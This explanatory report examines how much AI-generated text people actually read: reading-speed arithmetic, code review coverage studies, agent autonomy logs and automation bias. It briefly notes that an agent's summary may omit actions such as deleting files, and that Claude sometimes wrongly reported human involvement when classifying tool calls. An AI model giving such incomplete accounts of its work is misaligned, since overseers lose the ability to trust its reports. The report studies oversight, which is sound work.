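# Human oversight of AI-generated text: how much is read, and who answers for what is not

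## Reading, reviewing and approving: the terms and the arithmetic

Human oversight of AI-generated text means having people read, check and accept what AI systems write before anyone relies on it. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write this text, which includes emails, legal drafts, research reports and computer code. A growing share comes from agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps, with little human input between steps.

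Human oversight of AI-generated text assumes that the person responsible for a text has time to read it. In software, that assumption is already doubtful. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing at least 75% of their new code. They expect the volume of output to threaten human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow. Much of that expectation rests on simple arithmetic about reading speed, but the terms need defining first because "somebody checked it" can mean several different things.

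### Five states of one report

For example, a manager might have to approve a 40-page market report written by an AI system before it goes to her company's board. On page 31, one region's sales are mistakenly given in thousands, while every other table uses millions, and the recommendation on page 3 relies on that region's figure. When she clicks "approve", any of the following may be true.

- She never saw the report. It sat in a batch of thirty files, and she accepted the batch.
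- The report was on her screen. She scrolled to the end during a phone call, because the button only works there.
- She skimmed it, which took four minutes and got her through the summary, the headings and page 3.
- She reviewed it. That is, she read it in order to judge it, compared the tables with the company's own sales figures, and stopped at page 31.
- She understood it. With the report closed, she could explain to the board why the recommendation follows from the evidence and which finding would overturn it.

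The document system records the reviewer's name, the date and the word "approved", whether or not she read the report. Approval is only the recorded act of accepting an output. If she leaves no written comment, it is a silent approval, and an outsider who looks at the record later can't tell whether she read the report carefully or approved it by reflex. If she never saw the report, or had it on her screen but didn't read it, it went to the board as unread output, meaning text a model produced that no person read before somebody used it. If she skimmed it, the report was partly read; she may have read page 3 but not page 31.

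A person can also review a text without understanding it. A reviewer might trace every number in a market forecast to its source, catch an error, and still not know whether the forecasting method suits that market. Anthropic reports how far it has automated its research using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. On that scale, Claude "leads" a piece of research when it completes most of the work and a human supervises, corrects course and approves the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, this definition doesn't require the human to understand the work.

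They go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems right if approval is taken as evidence of the text's quality. But clicking "approve" still determines whose name is on the report when the board asks about page 31.

Accountability for the report has two parts, which can fall to different people. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify an output to those it affects, and liability is the duty to bear the legal or financial consequences. If the board leases a warehouse based on page 3, the manager owes the board an explanation and the company owes the rent. An insurer can take on liability without being able to explain any of the report, while a junior analyst who knows it thoroughly may have no liability. Someone who approved the report unread can still have to pay for the damage, but she can't explain the report without reading it first.

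### Coverage, depth and the faults that get through

An organisation that handles thousands of outputs needs rates as well as the state of each output. Review coverage is the share of outputs that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. Review depth is how closely a reviewer examined an output, which researchers usually infer from comments, time spent or edits. The fault rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs given to a reviewer that she recognises as faulty.

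Suppose a company produces 1,000 reports a year and 50 of them are faulty. Reviewers read 40% of the reports and notice half of the faulty ones they read. If faults are equally common in the reports they read and the ones they skip, they catch 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 faulty reports, and 40 get through. Now suppose management doubles coverage to 80% with the same staff, so each report gets half the time, and the detection rate drops to 25%. The reviewers still catch 10, and 40 still get through. Detection won't necessarily fall in proportion to reading time, but the example shows that a coverage figure alone isn't enough to work out how many faults are missed.

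Coverage also depends on who counts as the author. When an employee asks an agent for a report and is the only person to look at it, the report counts as reviewed if the agent is the author but unreviewed if the employee is.

### How many people it takes to read everything

Review capacity is the amount of output the available people can review in a given time. Reading speed puts a ceiling on it:

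share read = (readers × words per minute × minutes of reading) ÷ words produced

The best estimate of reading speed comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University. *How many words do we read per minute?* pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. Brysbaert considers 300, which textbooks often give as the typical speed, an overestimate.

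Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and 100 tokens come to roughly 75 English words. Ten streams of text, each running at 50 tokens (37.5 words) a second around the clock, would produce 10 × 37.5 words × 86,400 seconds = 32.4 million words a day. One person reading 240 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 86,400 words, so reading all of it would take 375 people.

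A full-time reader covers 86,400 words a day, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the number of readers an organisation needs equals the number of words its systems write per second. A single stream writes 37.5 words per second and so needs 37.5 readers. The 40-page report, at 300 words a page, takes one stream five minutes and twenty seconds to write and the manager fifty minutes to read.

How much does the answer depend on the speed? Less than one might hope.

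| Pace | Words a minute | Words in six hours | Readers for ten streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 63,000 | 515 |
| The illustration | 240 | 86,400 | 375 |
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 108,000 | 300 |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 162,000 | 200 |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 234,000 | 139 |
| Limit beyond which understanding collapses | 1,000 | 360,000 | 90 |

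The skimming and scanning speeds come from the reading researcher Ronald Carver, and the limit of 1,000 words a minute comes from a review of speed reading that Brysbaert cites. Carver compared readers to drivers changing gear. Brysbaert doubts this theory and finds evidence for only one real change of gear, between reading a text and scanning it for something. So someone who claims to review at 650 words a minute is probably looking for things she already has in mind. That works for finding a missing signature, but works badly for finding a unit error she has no reason to suspect.

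Even 375 people is an optimistic estimate, because the studies behind the figure of 238 words a minute mostly tested comprehension with easy questions. Readers did not have to look up sources or redo sums, and the texts were not always hard. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, readers slowed from 262 words a minute on easy texts to 182 on difficult ones. At 182, the ten streams need about 495 people.

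By contrast, the assumption of non-stop writing makes the 375 too high, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two openly available models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five sets of test tasks. On one set, tools took up to 28.7% of the running time. If every stream paused for that share of the time, the 375 would fall to about 267.

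### How much text there is

Ten streams is a small operation. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scheme of "steps" of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. At the most advanced step, hundreds to thousands of agents run while people steer them and check exceptions. A thousand streams would need 37,500 readers.

The public figures for whole companies are far larger and easy to misread. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a month a year earlier, as Spider's Web reported in *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026). Of that traffic, about 19 billion tokens a minute passed through the programming interfaces that other software uses to call Google's models. That rate had reached nearly 32 billion by late October, according to a post by Pichai cited in *Google's token volume reflects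 internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026). The research firm Exponential View estimates that the world uses over 30 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026). China alone uses more than 140 trillion a day, according to *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026).

All of these count tokens processed, both input and output. There is far more input than output, and agents add to it because their software resends the growing record of the task to the model at every step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents used on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, mainly for this reason. People don't need to reread a page each time the software resends it.

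Estimating how much text is produced from the number of tokens processed requires a ratio of output to input, and good ones are scarce. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) gives data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models. On average, there were about 55 million tokens of output for every 734 million of input, so output made up 7% of the total. Applying that 7% to Google's 32 billion tokens a minute gives about 28 million words a second, which would take 28 million full-time readers to read. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the ratio comes from a different company in early 2025 and O'Shei believes that a significant part of Google's traffic is its own search engine and office software calling its own models.

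OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company's heaviest internal user gets through about 100 billion tokens a month, HotNews.ro reported in *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI*. If 7% of those tokens are output, reading that output would take some 2,000 people. Heavy use of agents probably pushes the output share well below 7%, but even at 1% the reading would take about 290 people.

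### The part that nobody is meant to see

Much of what a model writes is never displayed. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before answering, and agents also write commands to their tools and instructions to other agents. Usage statistics usually don't separate this text from the text that is displayed. For instance, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, counts reasoning as part of the model's output.

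Reasoning makes up a large share of model output in studies that measure it separately. For one of the two models that Yuan and colleagues tested, it was between 46% and 68% of output, depending on the tasks, and for the other it was between 29% and 41%. The share rises when the final answers are short relative to the work behind them. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 8.6 million tokens of reasoning and 1.8 million of ordinary output on a benchmark of text-processing tasks.

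The most useful breakdown may be one from a live system rather than a benchmark. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that handles alarms and passes part of the job to a second AI system, called a sub-agent. On average, each alarm produced 6,225 tokens of output, of which 391, or 6%, were ordinary prose by the main agent, the part most likely to reach a person. The sub-agent wrote 73% of the total.

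If the ten streams had this composition and people read only the main agent's prose, about 24 readers would be enough. Reading the code that both agents wrote as well would take about 124. Whether the gap between writing and reading looks manageable or hopeless depends heavily on which of these numbers one thinks is right.

The argument for the small number is that reasoning is scratch work, and a company doesn't read its employees' rough notes either. This argument is much weaker for tool commands, because they are the agent's actions. A command in the middle of the log may delete a folder or send an email, and the final summary may omit it. A reviewer who reads only the summary relies on the system under review to report its own mistakes. With some models, she has little choice about whether to read the reasoning. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*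 (2026) do not show their reasoning to users, although users pay for it.

### People did not read everything before, either

Requiring people to read AI output in full is strange if nobody did so for human writing. Most people who have installed software have accepted licence terms without reading them, and the "I agree" button records their approval just as the manager's document system records hers.

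People's minds wander even when they do read. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which Feng, D'Mello and Graesser showed participants a text one sentence at a time and occasionally asked whether their minds had wandered. Participants said yes for 36% of the sentences in easy texts and 42% in difficult ones, and they were less likely to answer a question about a sentence correctly when their minds had wandered. If a reviewer's mind wandered at the higher rate, she would absorb little from about 36,000 of her 86,400 words a day. In another study he cites, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation in a laboratory and 69 minutes at home. They understood it about equally well, though the two groups took the test at different times. If office reading resembles home reading, with its interruptions, the 375 roughly doubles.

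So the baseline is low. But reading rates don't count the writer, who goes through every sentence of a memo while composing it, even if no colleague ever opens it. By contrast, no one may ever have read a given paragraph of model output.

### Four ways to absorb the gap

An organisation can close the gap by hiring readers or by producing less. If it does neither, it has four ways to manage the gap. Ten readers would get through 864,000 words a day, or 2.7% of what the ten streams produce.

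They can let the queue grow. Nothing goes out unread, but each day of production adds more than 36 days of reading to the pile, so the work waits and the agents' speed is wasted. Bodkin and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own research if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

They can read less closely, which keeps nominal coverage high but reduces depth. This approach soon reaches its limit, because ten people would each have to read 9,000 words a minute to keep up.

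People can skip items by plan or by neglect. In a planned sampling audit, they read a selected part of the output to judge the whole. Unplanned skipping seems closer to what Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, describes. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as writing that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

Or they can use automated review, in which another program, usually also an AI model, reviews the first system's output. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, quoted in the same paper, sees no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one wrote, and thinks people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

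Records of code review already show signs of these adjustments. Except for letting the queue grow, each one leaves people reading less and monitoring more, a change that the word "oversight" tends to hide.

### Why monitoring is the wrong job to leave to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They can't automate everything, so the operator does the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

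Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring, for reasons that effort does not fix. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers may order the operator to keep a written log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator's skill also fades from lack of use. The first generation of monitors relies on skills learned from doing the work by hand, which later generations will not have.

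Bainbridge's most fundamental objection is that the operator has been given an "impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions in the first place, it is unclear what that check adds.

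Only some of this applies to text. A reviewer can go back a page or return to a report later, which an operator cannot do with a chemical reaction. A page of prose also gives the reader more to attend to than a source on which very little happens, so the half-hour limit should not be quoted as if it applied to editors. But faults are rare in both cases. If 49 reports in 50 are fine, the reviewer spends most of her time confirming that nothing is wrong, and pressing the approval button starts to resemble filling in the operator's log. The worry about skills also applies. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at reading code and finding its errors, which is most of what a reviewer does.

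A related weakness is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, links it to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the manager endorses the recommendation on page 3 although her own sales ledger contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when the manager sees no flag beside the table on page 31 and assumes the table was checked. The review also covers complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that usually works when other tasks compete for their time, as they do for most reviewers.

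Both experts and beginners show these tendencies. According to the review, practice alone does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The bias also affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second approver may not solve the problem. Telling reviewers to be careful is therefore unlikely to achieve much, but making them accountable may work better. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias. A manager who expects to explain page 31 to the board has a reason to read it, but she still needs the fifty minutes to do the reading.

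## Code review records: how much machine-written code gets a human reader

Programmers keep something close to a log of who read a piece of code before it was adopted, which offices rarely do for memos. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a page that shows the lines she would add and delete. Colleagues can comment on particular lines and submit a formal review, in which they approve the change, request corrections or only comment. Then somebody with permission merges the change into the program. GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, stores each step with an account name and a time, and anyone can download the records of public projects.

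That makes code the best-measured kind of AI output. It is probably also a favourable case for human oversight, because programmers were reviewing each other's work long before AI wrote code.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed records come from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers and asked them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on the use of AI coding tools. Over the study period, the share of pull requests carrying the company's label for AI-written changes rose from almost zero to about 90%.

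Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold from their early 2025 level. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review within months of the email. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39% of all pull requests at the start and about 21% at the end, while the share they only approved without comment stayed near 50%. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share approved without comment therefore rose from roughly 56% to 69%.

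Percentages can mislead, though, because the total was growing. If the 89% held in early 2025, then by the end of the period people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests and commenting on about 1.7 times as many, while the number that no person reviewed had risen about ninefold.

The typical reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. The amount of close reading each person did seems to have been roughly fixed, and the email did not increase it.

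Among changes that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth also took longer to merge. Before the surge, they took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Company-wide waiting times recovered because more and more changes skipped that review. Late in the period, the company began sending some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

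### Why flat merge and revert rates prove little

Over this period, the share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures could mean that the skipped reviews weren't catching much.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion. It measures how much reviewers let through, so it can hold steady while the code gets worse if they become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but their share of pull requests falls whenever the total grows faster than the number of reverts. He et al. estimate that AI use raised the number of reverts per developer 1.4-fold and the number of all pull requests 1.8-fold. On those estimates, developers were undoing more changes than before even though the revert share fell.

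Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it. People will notice a crash the same day, but a security hole can stay in the code for years, and will tend to stay longer if fewer people read the code. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers didn't have the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones.

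He and colleagues tried one indirect test of quality. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging a change without that label. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were mostly busier. The researchers conclude only that there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality and that they can't rule out other quality costs, which is as much as the data support.

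### Coverage across 224 organisations

A company in the middle of a productivity drive may be unusual. Bodkin and colleagues looked at public GitHub projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as human-reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

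For changes with no detected AI use, coverage was 77–78% in early 2024 and close to 80% in the later period. For changes with detected AI use, it was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their number of pull requests.

The measured review rate can change when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. In an invented example, fifty people on one project merge 100 AI-written changes and review 80 of them, while two people on another merge 400 and review 240. Across both projects, 320 of 500 pull requests are reviewed, or 64%. Weighting each project's rate by its number of contributors gives about 79%. In the real data for June 2026, 71% of AI pull requests and 79% of the rest were reviewed, but the weighted rate is 78% for both.

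The gap seems to come from projects where relatively few people merge a lot of AI-written code, and there is little sign that reviewers in general neglect AI changes. The weighted figure is the better guide to how a typical developer behaves, but the plain count is better for measuring how much code was merged without review.

Human review is far less common for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, or more than three a day. About half of their changes had a human review in early 2024. That share was below 30% from February 2026 and was 20% in June. The fall is smaller among projects that were active throughout, where the later share is about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators", but picked them by volume alone and did not check how much of the code AI wrote.

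In the combined monthly figures, coverage across all merged pull requests fell from about 76% in early 2024 to about 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the 42 accounts, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.0%, so most of the decline comes from those accounts.

The number of unreviewed changes still grew, from about 12,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to about 45,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because the later data include more projects. The 42 accounts produced about 17,000 of the 45,000. Another 21,000 came from other people and showed no sign of AI use.

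Review depth is harder to interpret. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention, but part of the drop comes from longer changes. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 770 lines with detected AI use and 600 without it in June 2026. Comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1, and the June 2026 figure was the same for both groups.

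Reviewers write about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and the changes are much longer. Longer changes usually need more attention, so it is reasonable to worry that reviews are less thorough. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which people had little reason to read even before AI.

### Where the figure of 79% comes from

Other studies of GitHub report much lower coverage. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that involve AI coding agents. Of 19,263 merged pull requests that people had opened with an agent's help, 15,219 (79.0%) received no comment or review from anyone except their creator and AI bots. In the same projects, the figure for merged pull requests without AI involvement was 19.8%.

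The contrast was sharpest for contributors with no earlier code in the project. About 87% of their merged AI-assisted changes drew no outside response, and the average one was merged after just over four hours. Gao and colleagues suspect that many of the tasks were easy, but they didn't examine them.

In their data, however, only 83 of 4,751 merged changes (1.7%) drew no human response when the agent opened the pull request from its own account. It would be odd if people scrutinised nearly everything agents submit but hardly anything their colleagues submit with the same kind of tool.

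A likelier explanation is that whoever opens the pull request counts as its author. The developer who gave the agent its task therefore counts as an outside reviewer when the agent opens the pull request, but not when she opens it herself.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of public projects, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. The rate of independent review for agent-written code is higher or lower than the rate for human-written code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking her own work.

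Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. But in the projects where they could compare agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The overall figure of 16% is therefore low in large part because of which projects the count includes.

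It may also partly reflect a strict definition, because Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed. In the company that He and colleagues studied, an approval without comments counts as human review. Under the stricter rule, its coverage at the end of the period would have been about 21% instead of 68%.

About 26% of the comments people wrote on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failed style check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues class as human review include one-word thanks and "lgtm", for "looks good to me".

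### Do people read AI-written code less than other code?

The studies compared different things, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. The figures below are shares of pull requests with some recorded human response.

| Comparison | AI-written | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues, June 2026, counted by pull request | 71% | 79% |
| The same, weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% |
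| Duma and colleagues, same projects | 30% | 31% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, early 2026 | approaching 86% | about 86% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged, a person opened it | 21% | 80% |
| The same, the agent's account opened it | 98% | 80% |

The company records allow the closest comparison. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the email, the difference in human coverage was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

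*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones but described largely the same range of checks for both. These checks were self-reported, and nobody observed them.

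In like-for-like comparisons, AI-written code gets a human reviewer about as often as other code. At the company, review has fallen for code in general, and on GitHub, comments per line have dropped sharply for both kinds. The simplest explanation is that reviewers have more code to review, so they read all of it less closely.

The "other" changes must include some AI-written code, which would make the two groups look alike even if reviewers treated them differently. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure is a minimum because some tools, including the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, leave no trace by default. The company's own label is probably more complete, but by the end only about a tenth of its changes lacked it.

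Review coverage also leaves out the author's own reading. A hand-written change with one reviewer has had two human readers, but an agent-written one has had only one unless the developer who requested it reads it too. So even where coverage is equal, people probably read AI-written code less.

### Whether reviewers relax with experience

By one measure, human review of agent-written code on GitHub has become more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to near 14%, the steady rate for human-written pull requests. Developers apparently reconsidered their early practice of merging agents' work unchecked.

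Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found what looks like the opposite. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

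Both findings can be true. More agent-written changes may get a reviewer while experienced reviewers object to fewer of them.

It is less clear that reviewers are getting careless. Developers updated the agents during 2025, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They argue that the drop in comments suggests habituation, since a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. That argument is not very strong, because better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but did not find the predicted shift towards lower-effort language in the comments.

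### What people at the AI laboratories say

The companies that build the most capable models keep most of their code private, and none publishes figures on how well its staff understand the code that agents write. The available evidence is a handful of remarks that Bodkin and colleagues collected.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who admits that he barely looks at raw code, writes that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. He adds that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny places Anthropic on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". By the third step, automatic reviews are among the main safeguards and people step in only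 for exceptions.

Sundar Pichai describes 75% of Google's new code as AI-generated and approved by engineers. The engineers may have read all of that code, but approval alone doesn't prove that they did.

These remarks are good evidence that some people at the laboratories have stopped reading much of the code, but they are weak evidence of how many. Selsam was arguing a case in a personal statement about the risks of AI, and the claim that there is no choice but to have a second model read the first one's work comes from an OpenAI researcher who posts under a pseudonym. Still, staff at two competing companies describe a similar change. The steady 77% coverage in public projects doesn't show what happens inside these companies, where the code, tools and incentives all differ.

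### What the records leave out

In the reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments became rarer. Most of the extra hours were probably waiting time, but review records don't show how long anyone looked at the code.

Comments are better evidence of reading than approvals, but only for the lines they concern. A reviewer who corrects a variable name on line 12 may not have read any further. She may also have asked an AI system to write the comment and posted it under her own name. Bots accounted for about 38% of all review entries at the company. Researchers can remove known bots from their data, but they cannot filter out AI-written text that a person has pasted in.

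Whether the reviewer understood the change is further out of reach, which is why Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning developers about their work directly.

The largest gap in code review records is the reading people do before anyone opens a pull request. One engineer spends an hour reading an agent's change in her editor, corrects two mistakes and merges it herself. Another merges the agent's first attempt without reading it. On GitHub, both changes can appear as merged without review.

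## Usage logs and surveys from other kinds of work

An email program records when somebody sent a message, but not whether she read it first. Most office software is the same, so researchers have to use indirect evidence to estimate how much AI output people read in work other than programming, such as the buttons people press while an agent works, the changes they make to a draft, or their answers to surveys.

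### Supervising an agent while it works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from the coding agent Claude Code. These logs cover the stage before anyone opens a pull request, which code review records miss. They also cover a growing amount of other work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that writing and data analysis rose from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to about 20% in April 2026.

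By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, and then it goes ahead without asking. Among people who had used it fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working to the moment it stops.)

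One reading is that people supervise less as they get used to the tool. Once they turn on automatic approval, the software no longer makes them look at an action before it happens. Even experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns and, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, leave more than 90% alone. Not every interruption involves reading, either. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in to inform or correct Claude in about 3 turns out of 100.

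Anthropic prefers a different interpretation, that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent. Beginners check each step before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and watch for trouble. There is some support for this, because experienced users interrupt more often, and people who had simply stopped paying attention should interrupt less. Manually approving a step also doesn't prove that the user read it.

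The logs are inconclusive. Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. The figures also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have favoured automatic approval from the start.

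Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correcting, so the drop doesn't show that staff stopped looking. But it also doesn't fit the simple view that people supervise more actively as they gain experience.

If Anthropic's reading is right, experienced users have moved from approving to monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. Most turns are too short for her half-hour limit on attention to matter, since the median lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

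The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each human instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, or ten minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The people best able to judge the output also had the most to read. Claude typically wrote about 3,200 words per instruction for users who seemed to be experts at the task, compared with about 600 for those who seemed to be novices.

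Anthropic has broader but less precise data on the agents that other companies build on its models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude made these classifications too, and when Anthropic's staff checked them by hand, they found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds. But it can't see whether a customer's employees review the work later in their own systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a person eventually reads.

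### Chats, documents and email

Chat logs may show when users doubt an answer, because they contain the users' own words. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or an app, with 8,621 in which it did not. When there was an artifact, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. But they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goals, according to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, which also warns that the data are correlational.

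People may question a polished document less in the chat because it puts them off their guard, or because they check it elsewhere. A user who receives a budget may open it in a spreadsheet program and spend an hour on the formulas, even though the chat log ends with "thanks". Someone who only wants a question answered is more likely to raise any doubts in the chat.

Time logs have a similar weakness. The software blog techtrenches.dev describes a six-month trial in which Microsoft randomised access to its AI assistant, Copilot, among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In months four to six, workers who took it up cut their time in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, by an estimated two hours a week, from an average of roughly twelve. Microsoft's data recorded the use of Outlook but not the contents of the emails, so they cannot show whether workers wrote emails faster or read less of what they sent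 and received.

### Draft replies to patients

Medicine offers better evidence, because some hospital software drafts answers to patients' messages and researchers can compare the draft with what the clinician sent.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* covers 12,844 replies, 9,621 of which had an AI draft available. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts, and usage ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists. Counted by reply instead of by clinician, the overall share was about 14%.

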